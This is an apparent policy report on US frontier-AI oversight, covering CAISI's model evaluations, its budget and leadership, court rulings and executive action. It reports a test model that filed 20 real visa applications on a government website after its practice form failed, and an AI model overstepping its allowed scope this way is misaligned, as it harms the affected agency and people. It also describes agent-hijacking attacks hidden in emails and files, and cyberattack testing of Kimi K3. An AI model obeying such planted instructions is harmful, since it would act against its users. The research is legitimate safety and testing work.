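One example of CAISI's work is the assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run it. The testers used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps from first access to completion. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the full attack.

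K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for attackers, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

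In a second test, the testers asked K3 to exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in about 20 of the 41 cases. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers might not get the same results.

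CAISI combines results from many tests into a single score. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half the tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead solves about 91 per cent (odds of 10 to 1). The score can be used to estimate how far one country's models trail another's, but it depends heavily on which tests are included. K3's overall cyber score came from the V8 test alone and is less certain than the others.

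| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek models | Security weaknesses; models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released six months before it |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Well behind the best American models at cyberattacks; safeguards did not stop it from trying |

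CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

All these reports concern Chinese models whose weights were public or soon would be. CAISI can test such models without any company's permission, and a federal safety law could have little effect on their developers. CAISI's results on American models, which Congress could regulate, go mainly to the companies that made them, so lawmakers who want to know whether a voluntary system works have little of the evidence CAISI has collected.

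CAISI is a small office, but it also develops advanced methods of its own. To study agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read, its staff built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote a program that starts with a set of attacks, keeps the most successful and varies them to find stronger ones. NIST says that ordinary security tests often make models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt in this way.

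### Which reports stopped

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results within government.

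Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should help test models but asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports helped outside researchers and warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI still published some assessments during the pause. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and CAISI (2026) put the findings online nine days later. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week, and the testers updated it on 12 August. Both describe the models' cyber abilities, which had apparently worried officials most.

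Findings on propaganda and censorship have disappeared from CAISI's evaluations, according to Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited reports that the latest evaluations left this out. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda. Fear of helping attackers might justify withholding details of a cyber test, but it would not explain this omission, because attackers gain nothing from learning that a chatbot avoids discussing Tiananmen Square.

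By 8 November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems accurate for the autumn but not for July. In late November, the centre's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment among its news.

### Who acts on the findings

Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how unevenly access to a new model can spread within government. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding security flaws that in April 2026 it released an early version only to selected companies and organisations, giving them time to find and repair weaknesses first. CISA is the agency responsible for protecting power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. It still had no access weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to expand CAISI.

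The institute does not explain the delay. Anthropic might have been slow to offer access, CISA might have been slow to arrange it, or the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models might have delayed it. CISA already belonged to CAISI's testing taskforce, so membership evidently did not guarantee access to the model.

The government showed in June that it could act forcefully, when the administration made Anthropic switch off a new model over security concerns. Sy and Hudgins call this step unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle between the Treasury secretary, the White House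 chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders, among others.

Transformer relies partly on other outlets' accounts of private meetings, and officials may have had classified evidence that no reporter saw. Still, the episode suggests that hiring experts may not be enough. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. But no official or company has a legal duty to listen to them.

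Like CAISI, the British institute has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer thinks it has more influence. The institute works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. The documents may understate CAISI's role, because CAISI shares its results in confidence and companies decide what to publish.

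### Changes at the top and the move towards the White House

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If the administration rules out candidates who worked at companies it dislikes, the government can't hire many of the people who know most about frontier models.

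Chris Fall, his successor, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. He resigned in July after three months. Khanna suggested that the White House had forced him out, but a department official said that the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but still had not done so by November.

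The White House has meanwhile taken more control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

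Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain such decisions in public.

Others think being closer to the president would give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The June episode gives this view some support, since the testers were mostly not involved in the discussions that decided what happened to Anthropic's model. Of the two officials, Cairncross was among those who directed CAISI to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo, while Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

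Intelligence agencies show that an adviser can influence the president without publishing everything. But Congress and the public would then have to trust the White House's account of the results. A law could let CAISSI staff brief the president but require them to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, with dangerous details removed.

### What $15 million buys

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Counting half the loan brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The president asked for $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared that request before Mythos was released.

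In May the Institute for Progress estimated how much CAISI would need to do everything in the AI Action Plan. It multiplied the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200 in 2025, by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. That gives about $350,000 per employee, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

The institute also budgets 10 per cent of staff costs for overheads, then 10 per cent of the combined total for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. Each dollar spent on staff therefore requires a budget of about $1.30 (1.1 × 1.18). At that rate, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $1 million of computing.

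| Annual budget | What it represents | Staff if all the money goes on people | Staff on the institute's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 43 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill to put CAISI into law | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | Institute's "limited" centre | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
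| $84 million | Institute's full centre | 240 | 185 |

The limited centre would run basic tests for cyber, biological and similar risks but do little with industry or foreign partners. The full centre would also test models more often and work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI. Its budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring and running the tests.

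The staff numbers are rough because the institute uses one rate for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The full estimate may also be too low because the institute assumes that many tests will last for years before they need major changes. Yet the best American models already complete The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts, so that test may soon no longer distinguish between strong models. A centre that has to keep building harder tests would need its designers permanently.

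The British institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of Britain's, counting only the $10 million appropriation. Transformer counts $15 million and says Britain's budget is almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, close to the estimate for a full American centre.

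The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its total budget to testing as Britain does. That is a poor target because testing a model costs about the same in either country, regardless of the size of the government's total budget.

### Pay, hiring and the losses of 2025

More funding alone would not bring in the experts agencies need, because frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times the top ordinary federal salary. NIST can exceed that salary limit, but only for some senior scientists.

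Britain's exemption from civil service pay limits is useful but less generous than it sounds. In 2025 its institute advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000, roughly half of it a special allowance for technical skills. That is about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound, slightly less than an American agency could already pay. The institute competes mainly with employers in London, where salaries are lower than in San Francisco, so copying its pay rules would probably achieve less in the United States.

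Kratsios told the July hearing that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short terms suit researchers who would not give up a career in industry, and they keep an agency's knowledge current. But staff then leave just as they have learned how government works, as technology fellows in Congress often do. Some will also be testing the products of a future employer.

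President Biden's October 2023 executive order began a hiring drive that the White House called an AI talent surge. Personnel officials let agencies skip some of the usual steps when filling AI posts, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to recruit 50 specialists for an "AI Corps". By July 2024 the White House reported more than 200 hires across government. That was a respectable start, although the total included people who would use AI in ordinary agency work and never test a frontier model.

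Much of this progress did not last. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, during which agencies can dismiss them easily, and in early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of them. The government also closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies. CISA lost about a third of its workforce that year. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, mentions 73 layoffs at NIST. Only some of those laid off could have worked at the AI centre, which never had the money to employ 73 specialists. It is unclear how many of the AI hires left government altogether.

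The administration later began recruiting again. In December 2025 it announced a US Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, who would serve for two years. But people who have just seen the government dismiss its new hires may hesitate to leave well-paid jobs to join. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, an ally of the administration, argues that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted AI's growing demand for electricity years ahead, but that the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity.

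### Putting the centre into law

No statute sets out CAISSI's responsibilities, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would set out those responsibilities in law. It would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and set up a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

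Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's proposal to raise the centre's funding to $100 million a year. Transformer reports that House rules barred the committee from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. That sum is only permission to spend, since Congress provides the money separately in its annual spending bills.

The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. The cap seems an odd choice for an office that is short of specialists, especially since its budget already limits how many it can hire.

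Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a charitable foundation to support NIST. The foundation could take money from companies and philanthropists to pay for fellowships and research partnerships that the government finds hard to arrange. That might help NIST recruit, but Congress would need strict rules on donations if frontier developers helped pay the people who test their models.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that H.R. 9363 would let the centre do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Permanent legal status might attract people who want a stable job, and it would make it harder for a future president to close the centre. The bill would not require any developer to submit a model for testing before release. Its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

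Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving the centre further, to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth. The Energy Department is the best suited technically, since its laboratories already have supercomputers, secure buildings and nuclear weapons specialists. A move would take time, and the centre would have to persuade its staff to follow.

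## How much can agencies and presidents do without a new law?

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, the executive branch has to rely on older statutes, executive orders and companies' promises. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and a president can direct how agencies use those powers but can't add to them. The Supreme Court has recently made it harder for agencies to claim broad powers and easier for presidents to control agency leaders.

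### From Chevron to Loper Bright

For forty years, judges deferred to agencies when a statute was unclear. The practice is named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 case about what Congress meant by a "stationary source" of air pollution. The Reagan administration read the phrase to mean a whole factory, which let a company install a dirtier machine if it cleaned up another one. The Supreme Court accepted this reading and set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it had not, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge thought another reading was better.

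The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now work out the best reading of a statute for themselves.

Agencies kept more power after *Loper Bright* than the headlines suggested. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term or fill in details, and courts "must respect the delegation", according to the ruling as quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024). The judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave adequate reasons. Courts also still defer to an agency's findings of fact, because the 1946 Act sets separate,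 more lenient standards for reviewing them.

If a statute covers "AI models", a judge would decide whether the term includes several models working together, because that is a question of law. On questions of fact, such as whether a particular model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, a court would normally accept the agency's answer if the evidence supported it.

### Major questions and nondelegation

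Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an unusually large power needs "clear congressional authorization". The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The justices have never said exactly how large a power must be for the doctrine to apply, but they have considered its economic and political significance, whether the agency had claimed it before, and whether Congress had refused to grant it. All of these factors would probably count against a federal licensing system for AI that rested on an old consumer or trade law.

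The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can give agencies, however clearly it writes the law. Opponents of a federal fund for telephone and internet access used the doctrine to argue that Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set what was in effect a tax. They lost 6–3 in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Congress must make clear "the general policy" that the agency must pursue and "the boundaries" of its authority. Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the main opinions emphasised proportionality, meaning that a wider power needs more guidance from Congress. This test is fairly easy to pass, and the Court has not struck down a statute under the nondelegation doctrine since 1935.

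The ruling also matters for bills that rely on private auditors. The FCC won partly because the private company running the fund gave the agency only non-binding advice. A statute that let a private auditor make the final decision on whether a developer could release a model would be more open to challenge.

### Two clauses in court

Suppose Congress passes one of two clauses. The first directs the Commerce Department to "ensure AI is safe". The second authorizes the department to define which models the law covers, considering their training compute and tested abilities, and to set testing standards for biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Under either clause, the department issues the same rule, which requires developers to test covered models for biological risk by a prescribed method and bars them from releasing any model that fails.

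| Question for the court | "Ensure AI is safe" | Power to define covered models and set testing standards |
|---|---|---|
| What does the statute mean? | The judge decides how far "ensure" and "safe" extend | The department may define covered models within the stated factors |
| Did Congress clearly authorise so large a power? | Probably not, for compulsory tests or a ban | Yes for tests, doubtful for a ban |
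| Did Congress give enough guidance? | A general policy, but hardly any boundaries | Both a policy and boundaries |
| Do the evidence and reasons support the rule? | The department must justify its threshold and method | The same |

The department could argue that "safe" is a deliberately flexible word. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that words such as "reasonable" may leave an agency some discretion. That argument might support published guidance on testing, but it would be much weaker for a rule that let officials keep a major product off the market. A court would more likely read the clause narrowly than strike it down, which would leave the department with little power to carry out its broad duty.

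The second clause would do much better, but a power to set testing standards does not obviously include a power to ban models that fail, so a court might strike down the ban. The drafters would need to spell out what happens after a failed test. Ted Lieu's Kill Switch Act is more explicit about enforcement. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident, once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials.

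Technical expertise matters most for the last question in the table. In a 1983 case on nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". But the agency must first give reasons for its prediction. If its staff could not explain why they chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or why their biology test predicts real danger, a company could defeat the rule in court even if the statute were perfectly drafted.

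A drawback of precision is that the department would have to go back to Congress if models became dangerous in a way the second clause did not name, such as by improving themselves without human control. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting the department add any risk that meets a stated test, such as a minimum number of deaths.

### Judges or legislators?

Critics think these rulings move technical decisions to people who know less about them. The Harvard programme sees *Loper Bright* as part of a wider effort by the Court to limit agencies' powers over health, safety and the environment. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, used AI as her example at the hearing in January 2024. She argued that Congress would want people who understand AI to settle the questions it could not foresee, and that judges were not competent to do so. The day before the Court issued *Loper Bright*, it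 published an air pollution opinion that repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, when it meant the nitrogen oxides that form smog. A chemist would be very unlikely to make this mistake, which the Court corrected and which did not affect the result.

Supporters reply that interpreting statutes is a judge's job, and that elected members should make the large policy choices because voters can remove them. They can also point to the instability that *Chevron* allowed. Between 2015 and 2024, as control of the FCC passed between the parties, the agency changed its position three times on whether broadband providers were subject to the strict rules for telephone companies. Courts applying *Chevron* had upheld both positions. In January 2025 a federal appeals court cited *Loper Bright* and ruled that the strict rules don't apply, which only Congress or the Supreme Court can now change.

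The supporters' argument works only if Congress legislates. Otherwise, judges apply old statutes to technology that Congress never considered. Still, *Loper Bright* has done little to limit federal AI regulation so far, because there is no broad AI statute for an agency to interpret. Once Congress passes one, the ruling could help those who want strict rules, since an administration hostile to the law could not weaken it merely by reinterpreting an unclear term.

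### The president's power over commissioners

Congress has often tried to protect expert agencies from political pressure by putting a commission in charge. The FTC, for example, has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party. Under a 1914 law, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

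In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any of those grounds. The Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* confirms that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to supervise and remove the officers who use it. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he allowed for some exceptions, such as the Federal Reserve.

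Congress could still create an AI commission with fixed terms, seats for both parties and a requirement that members have technical training. But if the commission enforced the law, the president could probably dismiss any member whose findings were unwelcome. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the Supreme Court's ruling and stresses that it gives the same power to any president. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Roberts wrote that officials can be accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove them. Slaughter had argued that her agency's independence was vital.

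An agency can have expertise without an independent head. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, even though the president has always been able to dismiss its head. Congress could shield some experts from the president's control by putting them in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress and does not enforce rules against companies.

### What presidents have done alone

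President Biden came closest to imposing a binding duty on frontier developers. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report on models above the 10²⁶ threshold and on how they protected the model weights. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industries important to national defence. Republican critics objected that he was using a law about wartime production to regulate software. The duty was modest, since it covered only information and did not let the Commerce Department block a release.

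In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A later president could try to restore the duty, as long as the Defense Production Act is still in force. Much of that law expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

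Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was weaker than the one his staff first prepared. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

Under the final version, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber skills to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary access period of up to 30 days applies only to these models. Because the designation depends only on cyber skills, a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon might never receive it.

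The order's firm instructions apply to the government. For example, the Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems. The attorney general must also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime. The order refuses compulsory licensing. King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security* quotes a White House post in keeping with that refusal, which said that oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". That same month, however, the administration made Anthropic switch off a new model, so a president can apply more pressure than the order's text suggests.

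The accord of 29 September relies entirely on companies' cooperation. Each signatory promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and that the government does not appoint the auditor. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the leaders of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) adds that the companies want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance.

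In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident at Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force told all developers to report such incidents immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the industry.

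The task force warned that it would not tolerate delays, but a presidential order cannot give it the power to fine companies. Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day, three federal agencies published advice on preparing for incidents, but companies do not have to follow it.

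### The FTC investigation

The FTC has legal power over AI companies. Its main statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can compel a company to hand over documents and testimony. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies for such practices and for possible harm to consumers.

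Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation also includes METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company, but Anthropic had already warned potential investors that the investigation could be expensive and force changes to its models.

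Under consumer law, the FTC could act more easily against false claims about AI safety than against dangerous models. Advertising safeguards that a company did not have would be a fairly ordinary case of deception. The FTC has long pursued companies that break their own privacy policies, so it might also act against one that publicly claimed to follow the White House accord and did not. An unfairness case is harder because the agency must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. A model that breaks into another company's systems may not injure any consumer, and one that might help someone build a weapon has not yet injured anyone.

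The FTC usually acts after harm has occurred, and it generally can't fine a company for a first offence unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Its powers to gather information may be more useful. On 28 October it ordered nine companies to explain within 45 days how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). It could use the same power to ask frontier developers about their safety testing, which would narrow the gap between what developers know and what the government knows without a new statute.

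The vote for those orders was 2–0, with no Democrats taking part. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more interested in the industry's leadership than in regulating it. Ferguson has said publicly that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. But since *Slaughter*, he would risk his job by pursuing a case that the president wanted to stop.

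The Justice Department announced its own task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its main targets as foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The task force may deter some attacks, but prosecuting hackers does not require developers to test their new models.

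### Speed and durability

| Instrument | Usual time to produce | Does it bind companies? | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Days to months | Only if an existing statute gives the power | A president revokes it |
| Voluntary accord | Weeks to months | No | A company stops complying |
| FTC case | Months to years | The company concerned | The agency or a court cancels the order |
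| Agency rule | About four years on average; export controls are faster | Yes | A new rule, an act of Congress or a court ruling |
| Statute | Months to decades | Yes | A new statute or a court ruling |

Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished in about that time. Congress could hardly have worked so fast. But the order includes no penalty for a developer that refuses access, and the next president could quickly revoke it.

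Orders can last when presidents of both parties find them useful. Bill Clinton's 1993 order on weighing the costs and benefits of major rules is still in force. That order concerns how the government manages itself, whereas the parties disagree about how much to ask of AI companies. A change of leadership can also undo an agency's enforcement. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, because the agency's new leaders thought the order burdened innovation.

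A statute is slower to pass but much harder to undo, because repeal needs both chambers and usually the president. Companies can therefore justify spending on compliance, and agencies can hire specialists for work that will probably continue after the next election. But mistakes in a statute are also hard to fix, such as the knowledge test in the 1998 children's privacy law, which gave websites a reason not to learn their users' ages. Much of the detail in a frontier AI law will soon be out of date, so Congress would do better to put the main duties and penalties in the statute and expressly let an agency revise the definitions and tests.

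## Does reliance on industry knowledge distort AI rules?

An agency that keeps a law's definitions and tests up to date has to know how the newest models work, and most people with that knowledge work for frontier developers. Officials can hardly avoid asking them, but their employers have a financial interest in the answers. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but that their view of chip sales is "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy".

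This danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. It can happen in several ways, and more government expertise would help against some much more than others.

### How an industry can shape its own rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can offer both in return for rules that keep competitors out. Each company gains enough from such a rule to pay for lobbying, while the cost falls on millions of customers who each lose too little to organise. For this reason, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. One example in AI would be a licence that only the richest laboratories could afford. In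 Stigler's account, nobody has to deceive the regulator, so even a fully informed official might accept such a rule.

In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described a different process, which she called "information capture". Agencies must consider significant comments, so a company can take up officials' time by submitting thousands of pages of technical argument. Groups with little money drop out because they cannot follow the material or afford to reply. According to *Public Pressure*, a study of campaigns aimed at agencies, technical information carries particular weight in agencies' legal setting, and well-resourced organisations often flood them with it. In-house experts are probably most useful here, because they can tell which of the material matters.

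Officials may also come to share an industry's assumptions without anyone paying or misleading them. James Kwak, who studied financial regulators, called this "cultural capture" in 2013. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, know socially or look up to. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for shared assumptions in six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. If everyone at a hearing assumes that rapid progress is inevitable, for example, senators will discuss how to manage it, not whether to slow it down. This influence is especially hard to prove, since people may share an assumption simply because it is correct.

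### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 2013 that researchers can't infer capture just because a rule suits an industry. The rule may also suit the public, or officials may have arrived at it without pressure. He wanted them to set out a defensible account of the public interest, then show that the rule had moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of that move.

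President Trump's June 2026 order on AI testing meets part of this standard. Industry pressure probably changed the text, since he reportedly abandoned a broader version after calls from technology executives. But people who think government oversight of models would hold back innovation would see those calls as good advice.

### Who gives agencies evidence

Unlike private calls, which leave few records, most public comments on proposed rules are available to anyone. In November 2026 Tran and colleagues published a study of the evidence in comments on federal AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and from 208 results kept 40 dockets (the files for a proposed rule or a request for information) at 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

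They collected 13,698 comments, then dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. They also removed appendices, files that software could not read, and duplicates from mass campaigns. This left 2,664 comments.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations and checked its work against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. About 80 per cent of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81 to 90 per cent of those it should have found, depending on the type. Simple rules then sorted most sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the web for 2,714 citations that the rules could not sort. The researchers kept the 1,355 answers it was most confident about, checked 623 of them and found three mistakes. Sorting the commenters was less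 reliable, as the AI tool that classified organisations got about 84 out of 100 right in a test, though the researchers kept only its more confident answers.

They then compared comments of equal length, adjusting for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once. The last column below shows their baseline for businesses, about four citations in a comment of typical length, multiplied by each group's ratio.

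| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | 95 per cent confidence interval | Citations in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

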